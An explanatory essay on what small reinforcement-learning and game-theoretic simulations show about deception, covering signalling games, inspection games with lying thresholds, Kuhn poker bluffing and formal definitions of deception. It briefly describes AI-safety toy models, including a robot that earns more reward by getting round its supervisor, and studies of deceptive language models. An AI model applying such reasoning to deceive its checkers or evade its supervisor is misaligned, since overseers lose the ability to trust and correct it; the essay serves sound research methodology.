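# What small reinforcement-learning simulations can and cannot show about deception

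## What these simulations are and where they came from

A small reinforcement-learning simulation is a computer model in which very simple programs play a game repeatedly and adjust their behavior based on the payoffs they receive. Researchers use these simulations to study communication, and in particular the conditions under which one player comes to mislead another, how long the deception lasts, and what ends it. The games are toy models, deliberately simplified so that the researcher knows every rule and can try to isolate one mechanism. Most have only a handful of situations, signals and payoffs.

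### Two boxes and a prize

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, left or right, with equal probability. One program, the sender, receives the location and sends one of two signals, A or B. A second program, the receiver, receives only the signal and opens a box. The receiver earns a point if it finds the prize; otherwise, the sender earns the point. The signals have no meaning at the start. They don't directly affect the score or commit either program to an action, and the receiver cannot check them before it chooses. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

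Each of the two programs is an *agent*, something that takes an input and selects an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to select actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of sending A when the prize is on the left. The points are its *reward*. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes *reinforcement learning* as a family of techniques for improving a policy with reward as the main teaching signal. Nobody shows the agent which action was right. Saying that the sender "wants" the receiver to fail means only that the receiver's failure raises the sender's reward.

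One of the simplest learning rules works like drawing balls from urns. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes it this way for a game in which both players benefit from success. In the box game, the sender has one urn for each location of the prize, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. Suppose the prize is on the left. The sender draws an A ball from its left urn and sends signal A. The receiver, which has one urn for each signal, draws from its A urn and opens the right-hand box, which is empty. This earns the sender a point, so it puts the ball back and adds another A ball to the same urn. The next time the prize is on the left, it will send A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. The receiver earns nothing, so its urns stay the same.

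Four probabilities describe everything these agents can do in a given round. Let *p* be the probability that the sender transmits A when the prize is on the left, and *q* the probability that it transmits A when the prize is on the right. Let *r* be the probability that the receiver opens the left box after A, and *s* the probability that it does so after B. Then

probability that the receiver finds the prize = 1/2 + (*p* − *q*)(*r* − *s*)/2.

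The first bracket measures how far the signal depends on the prize, the second how far the choice depends on the signal.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and perfect honesty is not one here. Suppose the sender always signals A when the prize is on the left and B when it is on the right (*p* = 1, *q* = 0), and the receiver takes the signals at face value (*r* = 1, *s* = 0). The receiver finds the prize every time, so the sender does better by swapping its signals. The receiver then does better by reversing how it reads them, which gives the sender a reason to swap again. The only equilibrium is where both brackets equal zero, so that the signal doesn't depend on the prize and the choice doesn't depend on the signal. Game theorists call this *babbling*. The receiver finds the prize half of the time, as it would with no signal,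 so a sender that earns points only from the receiver's mistakes cannot cause more of them than chance would. Whether agents with urns reach this equilibrium depends on the learning rule.

Changing one payoff gives a cooperative version of the game, in which the sender also earns a point when the receiver finds the prize. The formula stays the same, but both agents score higher when it is large. This version has two equilibria with perfect communication, one in which A goes with left and one in which A goes with right. Babbling is still an equilibrium. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still uses this version, which it calls the "atomic 2-game", and its agents learn it with urns.

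### How small is small

Researchers call a model like this low-dimensional because it has few states, few actions and few parameters. This makes it practical to map the whole range of behaviour. If each of the four probabilities can take eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), there are 14,641 combinations, which a laptop can check in an instant. The advantage disappears quickly as the game grows. With ten boxes and ten signals, the two agents need 180 probabilities between them, and no computer could check every combination even at that coarse spacing.

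What the agents learn is just as compact. The urns in the box game hold eight counts, four for each agent. Other learning rules keep a value table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and each entry estimates the reward for taking that action in that situation. For this game, the table would also have four entries per agent. A researcher can read such a table and know what the agent will do. Even small neural networks are not readable in this way. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents on puzzles set on grids of at most ten squares by ten. Their networks were small by the field's standards, with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each, but had 10,000 connection weights between those layers alone. A large language model has billions of parameters, and no single one records what to say in a given situation.

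### Where the games came from

The oldest source is philosophical. In *Convention* (1969) David Lewis asked how signals could acquire meaning without a prior agreement about what they mean, and he answered with a game that Hu and colleagues set out in four steps: the sender observes a state of the world, sends a signal, the receiver sees the signal and acts, and both collect payoffs that depend on the state and the act. Lewis's players were rational and shared common knowledge of their situation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped both assumptions in *Evolution of the Social Contract* and, as *Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts, showed that natural selection could produce the same signalling. This step let very simple agents into the game, since an agent with two urns has no idea that it is playing one. Skyrms's later book *Signals* compares evolution with learning and, according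 to the *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, pays much attention to what obstructs signalling, for instance when one state is far more probable than the other. (If the prize is on the left nine times in ten, a receiver that ignores every signal already does well.)

The players in Lewis's game want the same thing. An economics paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), analysed what happens when players' preferences can differ. In its model, a better-informed sender signals to a receiver, who then acts. The closer the two players' preferences are, the more information the signals carry, in one sense. The paper thus treated conflict of interest as a matter of degree, with Lewis's game at zero and the box game at the maximum.

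Biologists came to the same structure by studying animals that bluff. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of the harmless scarlet kingsnake, whose stripes resemble those of the venomous coral snake. The resemblance deters predators as long as coral snakes are common enough. This literature defines a signal by its function of changing others' behaviour to the signaller's benefit. The definition doesn't require deliberation, so it suits simulated agents rather well.

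Magnus Enquist's game of threats did much to found the biological theory, and *The Handicap Principle*, a review of the field's history, places it among the first models of honest signalling. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, describes the rules. Two animals compete for a resource. Each is weak or strong and knows only its own strength. Each gives one of two free signals, then flees, attacks, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. A weak animal cheats by giving the strong animal's signal. Enquist found that honesty can hold even though the signals are free, provided that a cheat cannot escape when a strong opponent attacks and that fights do enough harm. A more recent model, in Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw's *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (2024), divides the contest into display, light physical contact and fighting.

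AI-safety researchers began building their own toy worlds in the mid-2010s. The software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn had suggested a model in which people could analyse the problem of controlling an AI system without loaded words such as "consciousness" and "intentionality". Stuart Armstrong responded in September 2015 with *A toy model of the control problem*, a block-pushing world in which a robot can get slightly more reward by getting round its supervisor. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a browser implementation, has a board of five squares by seven with six blocks, which allows tens of millions of arrangements. For *Toy model of the AI control problem: animated version*, Armstrong simplified the world until he could write out the expected reward of every action in every situation. Leike and colleagues' grid puzzles followed in 2017. In 2025, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited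 Deception?* put language models into two-by-two games with a message channel.

### What a small model offers

Leike and colleagues argue that simple worlds make the learning problem easy and reduce confounding factors in experiments. They add that these worlds can serve as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in one is unlikely to behave well in a harder environment. Passing such a check, however, gives little assurance that the algorithm will behave well in other environments.

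A researcher who knows all the rules can also change one payoff, keep everything else the same, and attribute the difference in the results to that payoff, as with the switch from the hostile box game to the friendly one. In richer simulations, it is hard even to tell what the agents are communicating. Lazaridou and Baroni describe two neural-network agents that learned to signal about photographs of some 500 kinds of object. When experimenters replaced the photographs with random visual noise, the agents communicated nearly as well as before. Their signals had therefore never been words for dogs or cars, though nobody had noticed this from the scores.

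These simulations are also easy to repeat, but writers cause confusion by using "large population" for two different things. An *ensemble* is a set of independent runs of the same model, each with its own random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), and agents in different runs never interact. Leike and colleagues, for example, trained an ensemble of 20 runs for each of their agents, but they discarded the worst quarter and averaged over the remaining 15, which hides some of the failures. A *population* is a set of agents that interact with one another inside a single run.

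An ensemble of many separate runs shows how much of an outcome is luck, while a population of many agents in one run can produce effects that don't occur with only two. Graesser, Cho and Kiela, whose work Lazaridou and Baroni review, found that two agents would each develop a private code, but adding a third was enough for a shared code to emerge. Repeating the two-agent game would never reveal this. Agents in the same run may all have followed the same early accident, so together they count as one observation of how such a run can end. A study with 1,000 runs of 100 agents each therefore has 1,000 independent results, not 100,000.

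### The main doubt

The obvious objection is that the modeller has built in the result. The sender in the box game earns points when the receiver errs, so it is unsurprising if learning produces misleading signals along the way. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses the term "deceptive reinforcement learning" for work that deliberately trains on a deceptive objective, and the box game comes close to this. A simulation is more informative when the reward is for something else, such as food or territory, and misleading signals turn out to earn more of it. Readers of Armstrong's post similarly objected that the robot had a poor reward when a correct one was easy to write. One reply conceded that an example simple enough to make the problem clear is also easy to dismiss.

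The objection is reasonable, but weaker than it seems. All of a model's consequences follow from its assumptions, including consequences nobody foresaw. In the box game, babbling follows from the payoffs just as surely as the temptation to mislead does, but it is less obvious.

A more serious worry is that a result may hold only for the toy model. Adding a single state can be enough to overturn it. In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that urn learners eventually reach perfect communication in the friendly game with two states, two signals and two acts. Hu and colleagues then studied games of any size and proved that learners can, with positive probability, settle permanently on an imperfect code. With three states and three signals, for example, the sender may use two signals for one state and the remaining signal for both of the others, so the pair succeeds only two times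 in three.

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the size of the game. In one of Leike and colleagues' puzzles, a foe predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose next and puts the reward in the other, so the best policy is to choose at random. Two algorithms faced the same payoffs but learned different behavior. A2C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, learned to choose almost at random. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action and makes some random moves in order to learn, instead walked into a wall until a random move carried it left or right. This worked until the training schedule had cut random moves to one in a hundred.

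Enquist's game of threats produced an open dispute of this kind. Szalai and Számadó simulated evolving populations with 8 strategies, tried more than 10,000 settings of the costs and benefits, and found a variety of outcomes, some honest and some with a stable share of cheats. Hamblin and Hurd allowed all 324 strategies, tried 12 settings, and found no signalling at all. Számadó later reran the game with the full set of strategies, crossing two versions of the payoffs with two kinds of starting population and using settings from both sides of the dispute. This was a reasonable way to settle it, although he was a party to it. Honest and cheating equilibria both evolved readily, and the results depended most on the range of settings and the mix of strategies in the starting population. Signalling evolved more easily from a few strategies than from a random mixture, so Hamblin and Hurd's result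 reflected their particular starting populations and costs.

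## Choosing a game and solving it on paper

A modeller needs to know what the payoffs alone imply before crediting a result to a learning rule or, as in the dispute over Enquist's game, to a starting population. For games this small, working that out takes about a page of algebra. A modeller who skips it can run a simulation for days and then report, as a finding about deception, a number that could have been calculated from the payoff table.

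### A reporting game

Suppose an agent files reports and a checker examines each one with probability *p*. An honest report earns 2 points. A false report earns 10 if the checker misses it and costs 20 if the checker catches it. On average, then, a false report earns

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

Lying earns more than telling the truth when 10 − 30*p* is greater than 2, or when *p* is below 8/30 (about 0.267). If the checker examines 20% of reports, a lie earns 4 points on average, twice as much as the truth. At 30%, it earns only 1.

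If someone trains a thousand agents on this game at many different checking rates and plots how often they lie, the graph will show lying drop sharply at a little over one check in four. That threshold is the solution to 10 − 30*p* = 2, so the graph reflects the payoffs chosen for the game and is not a discovery about deception. With a penalty of 50 instead of 20, the drop would have come at 0.133.

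A small change in the rules also moves the threshold, and a programmer can make it by accident. In the version above, the agent files one report, so lying means giving up the 2 points for honesty. If the code lets the agent file a false report in addition to its honest one, it keeps those points, and lying raises its score whenever 10 − 30*p* is above zero, which puts the threshold at 0.333. At a checking rate of 30%, the agent then does best by lying, whereas under the original rule it does best by being honest, with the same payoff table. The description "agents may submit false reports" fits both rules, so two teams could publish opposite findings without either having made a mistake.

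On paper, the graph is a sharp step, because an agent that maximises its average score always lies when *p* is below the threshold and never lies when *p* is above it. Learners usually produce a slope. At *p* = 0.25 a lie earns 2.5 points on average, only half a point more than the truth, but each lie scores either 10 or −20, with a standard deviation of about 13. An agent would need about 675 false reports to bring the standard error of its average down to half a point. The payoffs determine where the graph drops, but its steepness depends on the learning rule and on how long the agents train.

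### When the checker also chooses

In the game so far, the checker is only a number. Suppose instead that it is a second agent, which loses 1 point for each check and gains 5 for each lie it catches. If a fraction *q* of reports are false, a check earns 5*q* − 1 points on average, and not checking earns 0.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the reporter always lies, the checker does best to check every report, and the reporter then does better by being honest. Checking honest reports wastes points, so the checker stops, and lying becomes the better choice again. In the only equilibrium both players randomise, and a player will randomise only if its two options earn the same. For the checker this requires 5*q* − 1 = 0, so *q* = 1/5 and one report in five is false. For the reporter it requires 10 − 30*p* = 2, so *p* ≈ 0.267 and the checker examines about 27% of reports.

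The equation for *q* does not include the reporter's gains and losses. Doubling the penalty for a caught lie from 20 points to 40 changes the reporter's equation to 10 − 50*p* = 2, so the checking rate falls to 16% and the lying rate stays at 20%. The share of all reports that are false and escape a check rises from 14.7% to 16.8%. Doubling the points deducted for making a check, however, doubles the lying rate to 40%.

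The same experiment gives the opposite result when the checking rate is fixed. If the checker examines 20% of reports whatever happens, doubling the penalty cuts the average value of a lie from 4 points to 0, and lying stops. This simulation would support the conclusion that harsher punishment deters deception, while the other would contradict it. Both results would be correct for their own games, so a reader needs to know which game the modeller ran.

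Social scientists argued about this result in the 1990s, with criminals and police in place of reporters and checkers. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, a heavier penalty has no effect on criminal behaviour at equilibrium. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the argument holds only in some cases. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) objected that it depends on assuming that police and criminals move at the same time and that both face all-or-nothing choices.

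Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, recounts the exchange and solves a version with several levels of violation. The fines determine which levels the offender randomises between, but the probability of each level depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. Small changes in the fines therefore don't affect those probabilities, but large ones can produce a different equilibrium. The same is true of the reporting game. If a caught liar still kept 3 points, lying would score higher than honesty even when the checker was sure to check, so the reporter would always lie and the checker would always check.

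The order of moves matters at least as much. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. Suppose each lie also does the checker 10 points of harm, which a check comes too late to undo. If both players move at once, this harm doesn't change the equilibrium, because it is the same with or without a check. The checker then loses an average of 2 points per report. If the checker can announce a checking rate of 27% and stick to it, lying stops and it loses only 0.27 points per report. The penalty now matters too, because doubling it would let the checker announce 17% instead.

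Without the 10 points of harm, the checker gains only from catching lies, and commitment leads it to encourage them. It does best to announce that it will check 26% of reports, which is just low enough for the reporter to lie every time. This earns the checker about a point per report. A simulation might well produce an overseer that keeps deception going in this way, but the behaviour would come from the modeller's decision to reward catching lies rather than honesty.

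### How much a biased sender can reveal

A report in this game is either true or false. The model that Sobel and Crawford analysed also allows messages that are true but vague. In its standard example, the state is a number ω, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a number *a*. The receiver loses (*a* − ω)² and the sender loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², so the message affects these losses only through *a*. The *bias*, *b*, is how far the sender's preferred action lies above the receiver's.

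Exact reports cannot last in this game. Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the receiver takes every number at face value. A sender that sees 0.50 will report 0.62. A receiver that knows this will subtract 0.12, the sender will then add 0.24, and so on without end. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range into intervals, or cells, and reveals only which cell contains the state. (Their original proof had errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.)

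The cells follow from a condition on their boundaries. A receiver that knows only the cell does best to choose its midpoint. Now take three neighbouring cuts *x* < *y* < *z*. A sender that sees exactly *y* must be indifferent between the message for the cell below and the message for the cell above, since otherwise senders near the cut would switch. The action it wants is *y* + *b*, so this must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

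*y* + *b* = ½ [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

Each cell is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest cell has length ℓ and there are *N* cells, their lengths add up to *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this total must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, *N* cells are possible only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

For *b* = 0.04, the left side is 0.96 with four cells and 1.6 with five, so four is the maximum. The lowest cell has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01 and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, which puts the cuts at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. For *b* = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 with two cells and 1.44 with three, so two is the maximum, with the cut at 0.26. When *b* is 0.25 or more, two cells are impossible and babbling is the only equilibrium.

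The two-cell case shows why a biased sender tells the truth. The receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". A sender that sees 0.20 wants the receiver to choose 0.32. It honestly sends "low" because the resulting action is only 0.19 too low, while "high" would lead to an action 0.31 too high. The sender would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but the code has no message for that. More conflict of interest in this game makes messages vaguer but doesn't produce more lies, so the game is a poor choice for studying false beliefs.

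The vagueness hurts the sender as well. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average losses at *b* = 0.12. The receiver loses 0.035 in the two-cell equilibrium, 0.083 under babbling and nothing under full honesty. The sender loses 0.050 in the two-cell equilibrium, but would lose only 0.014 if it could commit to revealing everything. Both players would prefer an honest sender, but the rules give the sender no way to make that commitment.

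This solution is less definite than the one for the reporting game. Wherever an equilibrium with four cells is possible, equilibria with three, two and one are possible too, so the payoffs limit how much communication can occur but don't determine how much does. Experiments can test that, and their results differ by type of agent. In simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, reinforcement learners tended to convey less as the bias grew, whereas the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed nearly everything.

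The game solved on paper should also have the same states as the game in the code, because tabular learners need a finite list of states and that list can change the solution. Suppose a modeller sets *b* to 0.04 and uses eleven states from 0 to 1, spaced 0.1 apart. A sender that sees 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.34. If the sender tells the truth, the receiver chooses 0.3, which is 0.04 away. The nearest lie leads the receiver to choose 0.4, which is 0.06 away. Full honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although it is not one in the continuous game. With 21 states, spaced 0.05 apart, the nearest lie gives 0.35, so the sender prefers to lie. In general, full honesty is an equilibrium whenever the gap between states is at least 2*b*. Someone who compared learners on the eleven-state grid with the solution to the continuous game would conclude that learning makes agents unusually honest,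 when the honesty came from the spacing.

### Kuhn poker

Poker is a familiar game in which misleading an opponent can be profitable, and its smallest standard version has three cards. In Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, two players each put one unit in the pot and receive one card from a pack numbered 1, 2 and 3. They then take turns to bet one more unit or pass. Two bets or two passes in a row end the hand, and the higher card wins. A player who passes after the other has bet gives up the pot. A player bluffs by betting with the 1, which can win only if the opponent gives up. A bet puts a unit at risk, so it is not cheap talk.

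The bluffing rate follows from the same reasoning as the lying rate in the inspection game. Suppose the first player holds the 2 and passes, and the second player bets. The second player must hold the 3, with which it always bets, or the 1, with which it bets with some probability *k*. Giving up costs the first player 1 unit. Matching the bet wins 2 units against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3. The two options are equally good when

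(2*k* − 2)/(1 + *k*) = −1,

which gives *k* = 1/3. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player would always match the bet. If it bluffed less often, the first player would always give up, and bluffing would become worth doing more.

Kuhn found that the second player has only one optimal strategy, which is to bluff with the 1 a third of the time after a pass and match a bet with the 2 a third of the time. The first player has a range of optimal strategies. It can bet the 3 in the first round with any probability, as long as it bets the 1 a third as often and adjusts how often it matches a bet with the 2. Its bluffing rate with the 1 can therefore be anywhere from zero to a third. With any of these strategies, it loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand against an optimal opponent, or about 5.6 units per hundred hands.

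Two simulations could therefore both learn the game perfectly and still end with very different amounts of bluffing by the first player. That difference would not show that one learning algorithm is more "deceptive" than the other.

Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. When the bet is half the ante (the amount each player puts in at the start), the second player bluffs with the 1 a fifth of the time. The rate rises with the bet, to nearly a half when the bet is just under twice the ante. At twice the ante, in one solution neither player bluffs. An experimenter who picked large bets could see no bluffing and conclude that the agents were too simple for it.

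### Design choices

The first choice is usually how much the players' interests conflict. The hostile two-box game has only its babbling equilibrium, in which nobody is misled, but deception can last if the conflict is partial. Suppose that in 70% of rounds the sender earns its point when the receiver finds the prize, and in the other 30% it earns its point when the receiver fails. The receiver cannot tell which kind of round it is in. In one equilibrium, the sender signals truthfully in the friendly rounds and lies in the hostile ones, and the receiver believes every signal because seven in ten are true. The receiver is in the same position as the predator that avoids every striped snake. The modeller sets the 30% rate of false signals by choosing the share of hostile rounds.

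A penalty for lying has less effect than one might expect. In a version of the original, fully hostile two-box game, signal A has the fixed meaning "left", signal B has the fixed meaning "right", and the sender loses *c* points for each false signal. If *c* is more than 1, the penalty exceeds anything a lie can earn, so the sender is honest. If *c* is less than 1, half of the signals are still false in equilibrium. The receiver follows the signals more often as the penalty rises, but still finds the prize only half the time. If it treats both signals alike, it follows them with probability (1 + *c*)/2, which is 75% when the penalty is half a point.

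In other games, such penalties have a more gradual effect. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the Crawford and Sobel model with a second kind of message, in which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff. As this penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

Checks can also miss lies, a possibility the reporting game has so far excluded. If a check detects only half of the lies it examines, the checker must examine 53% of reports, rather than 27%, to deter lying. When the checker chooses freely, the equilibrium lying rate doubles to 40%, because each check is worth half as much to the checker.

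Repeating the game can deter lying, because a sender caught in a lie loses points in future rounds. Suppose a sender earns 2 points per round for as long as the receiver trusts it. A lie earns 10 points once, after which the receiver finds out and the sender earns nothing more. If each round leads to another with probability *d*, staying honest earns an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*) points, which is at least as good as lying when *d* is at least 0.8. This deterrent fails if the players know which round is last. A sender that lies in the last round has no future points to lose, so the receiver has no reason to trust it there. The sender then has no reason to be honest in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Simulated episodes often have a fixed length, so it matters whether the agents can observe how many rounds remain.

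The modeller must also decide whether the sender may stay silent, and what it may say if it speaks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. In one such game, a seller knows the quality of its goods, a number between 0 and 1, and wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. It can prove the quality or say nothing. If the buyer assumes that silent sellers have average quality, 0.5, every seller above 0.5 will offer proof. The silent ones then average 0.25, so every seller above 0.25 will offer proof, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking. Agents that learned to disclose everything in this game would be responding to the ban on lying. Under cheap talk, silence is just another signal, and it could come to mean "left" in the friendly two-box game.

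### A test for built-in results

Before running a simulation, it is worth asking which outcomes it could produce that the algebra has not already determined. If there are none, the simulation can only confirm that the code works. That check is still useful, and the solved game makes it easy. In the reporting game with a free checker, if a programmer sets both agents to the equilibrium probabilities, the reporter should average 2 points per report and the checker 0, and neither should be able to do better by changing its strategy alone.

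*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) applies a version of this test to language models playing games in which agents publicly announce an action before choosing one. Before any model plays, a program counts how many of the possible announcements give an agent an opportunity for each category of lie. If a game has no opportunities for strategic lying, the absence of strategic lies in it is not evidence about the model. The count also makes comparisons fairer, since the same agent may lie more in a game with twice the opportunities.

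For the games in this section, the division looks like this:

| Game | Already fixed by the payoffs and rules | Still open to simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting game, fixed checking rate | Lying pays only when *p* is below 0.267 | How long a learner takes to stop lying, and how often it lies near the threshold |
| Reporting game, checker chooses | The only equilibrium has 20% lies and 27% checks | Whether two learners settle there or keep chasing each other |
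| Two boxes, 70% friendly rounds | Trust with 30% false signals is an equilibrium, and so is babbling | Which of them learners reach, and how often |
| Sobel and Crawford game, *b* = 0.04 | No equilibrium has more than four cells | How many cells learners use, and whether they reach an equilibrium at all |
| Kuhn poker | The second player bluffs a third of the time with the 1 | Where the first player's bluffing rate ends up between zero and a third |

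Most entries in the right-hand column concern either time or which of several equilibria the agents reach. Both depend on the learning rule, so a finding about either needs to be tested under more than one rule.

When a simulation contradicts the algebra, the modeller may have solved a different game from the one the agents played. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example from traffic. Drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel time of 1.5. After someone adds a free link between the routes, each driver does better individually by using it, but when they all do, everyone's travel time rises to 2. Selfish learners given the link would score worse than before, but as Garrido-Merchán points out, the lower score may be the correct equilibrium of a different game rather than a training failure. Adding silence or a second signal to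 a deception game also changes the game, so the modeller needs to solve it again on paper before interpreting the scores.

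## Deciding what counts as deception and measuring it

A sender in the two-box game is only a few counts of balls. It has no beliefs about the receiver and no intentions, so it cannot deceive in the everyday sense of trying to create a false belief. Strictly speaking, it cannot lie either. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, which requires words with an accepted meaning. Signal A has only whatever meaning it has acquired in the two agents' play so far. To report how often such agents deceive, a researcher has to choose a definition, and two reasonable definitions can classify the same round in opposite ways.

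Animals raise the same difficulty. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell sorted their deceptions into four levels by what produces them. At the first level, the animal's appearance deceives, as when a harmless snake has a venomous snake's stripes. At the second, the animal responds to a trigger. For example, a female *Photuris* firefly that detects males of another species imitates the flashes of their females and eats the males that come. The third level requires learning, as when a dog limps because limping has gotten it attention before. At the fourth, the animal plans its deception, using some idea of what its victim believes.

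On Mitchell's scale, an urn sender that keeps sending a misleading signal because the signal has earned rewards is at the level of the limping dog. If the programmer switches off learning and runs the finished policy, the same sender drops to the level of the firefly. It cannot reach the top level without a model of the receiver. The scale classifies the deception in a simulation, but a researcher still needs a test for whether a given signal is deceptive.

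### Definitions without intention

Skyrms proposed a test in *Signals* that even bacteria could pass. As Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, summarise it, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading it. The formal version starts from the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q*, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write as

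*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [*P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*)].

The information a signal carries about a state is positive if the signal raises the probability of that state, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it leaves it unchanged. For Skyrms, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if agents send it systematically and, compared with what each would earn if the receiver knew the true state, the sender earns more and the receiver earns less.

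Fallis and Lewis try this on a game from Skyrms's book, which they turn into a story about mating. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. She sends a free signal, and the male, who cannot see her type, chooses where to mate. Each table cell gives her payoff, then his.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
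| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. After the shared signal, the male gives each of the two types a probability of 1/2. He chooses the beach, which then earns him 8 points, while dry land or water would earn him 5 on average. An amphibious female who sends this signal deceives him by Skyrms's definition. Her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial, which she is not, from 1/3 to 1/2. She earns 10 points and he earns 8, but if he knew her type, she would earn 2 and he would earn 10.

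This verdict is odd because the shared signal amounts to "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that deception means misleading someone to one's own benefit, but they argue that his formulas are too broad. On their view, a signal misleads when it leaves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth. The Brier score, a common measure of that distance, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the facts. When the female is amphibious, her signal lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.50, so the male's probabilities end up closer to the truth. Skyrms had also claimed to refute Kant's view that universal deception is impossible, but Fallis and Lewis reply that the signals in his example are not deceptive.

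The sender's benefit is also hard to define. In another version of the game, terrestrial and amphibious females have separate signals, but each type sends the other's signal two times in nine. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the probability of her true type drops from 1/3 to 2/9, so the signal misleads by either test. But the male goes to the beach after either signal, so she earns the same as she would have with the true one. She benefits only compared with what she would earn if the male knew her type.

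Martínez raises a different objection in *Deception as Cooperation*. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a single channel, and finds perfectly cooperative arrangements that count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. The forum post *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* explains that the sender is like an encoder and the receiver like a decoder, and that together they connect states to actions. If a channel has too few signals to distinguish every state, some states must share a signal.

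A change to the mating game gives a case of this kind. Suppose aquatic females can mate only in a fourth place, for 10 points each, and the species has only two signals, so at least two types must share one. If terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, the males average 8.7 points and the females 10, and no other code does as well for either sex. The amphibious female's signal still meets Skyrms's definition of deception. Calling it deceptive would be more reasonable if a third signal were available, because the females would then be withholding information that the males could use.

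Artiga and Paternotte would remove costs and benefits from the definition of deception. They want an account that separates deception from mere error and covers the cases that scientists and ordinary speakers recognise, in humans and other animals. People sometimes deceive without gaining anything. Fallis and Lewis concede that signalling games may miss some human cases, though they think most human deceivers do benefit. An animal's deception may also help its relatives at its own expense, and Fallis and Lewis account for this by counting benefits to the animal's genes. Artiga and Paternotte add that deception may involve no signal, as when a sea dragon looks like seaweed. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later paper in the same line, attributes part of the confusion to signalling games, because they direct attention to deceptive signals.

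They propose instead that a deceptive state has the *function* of causing a misinformed one. In biology, a trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why selection kept it. For a learning agent, the natural equivalent is the effect that led to reinforcement. The final table of counts doesn't contain the history of reinforcement, so to show that a signal has the function of misleading, a researcher needs the training log or a further experiment in which misleading is no longer rewarded.

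### Intention defined through behaviour

Another group of researchers kept intention and redefined it so that a program could check for it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, work with diagrams that show which variables in a game affect which others. Their definitions refer only to what agents do, or would do if the game were different:

- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false.
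- An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision. If the effect had already been secured, it would have decided differently.
- A sender *deceives* a target about a proposition if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the sender does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

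In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. The signaller averages 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 if weak signallers retreated and were attacked. When the signaller is weak, the opponent acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it has a false belief. A weak signaller would retreat and collect the extra point if the opponent were never going to attack, so it defends with the intention of preventing the attack.

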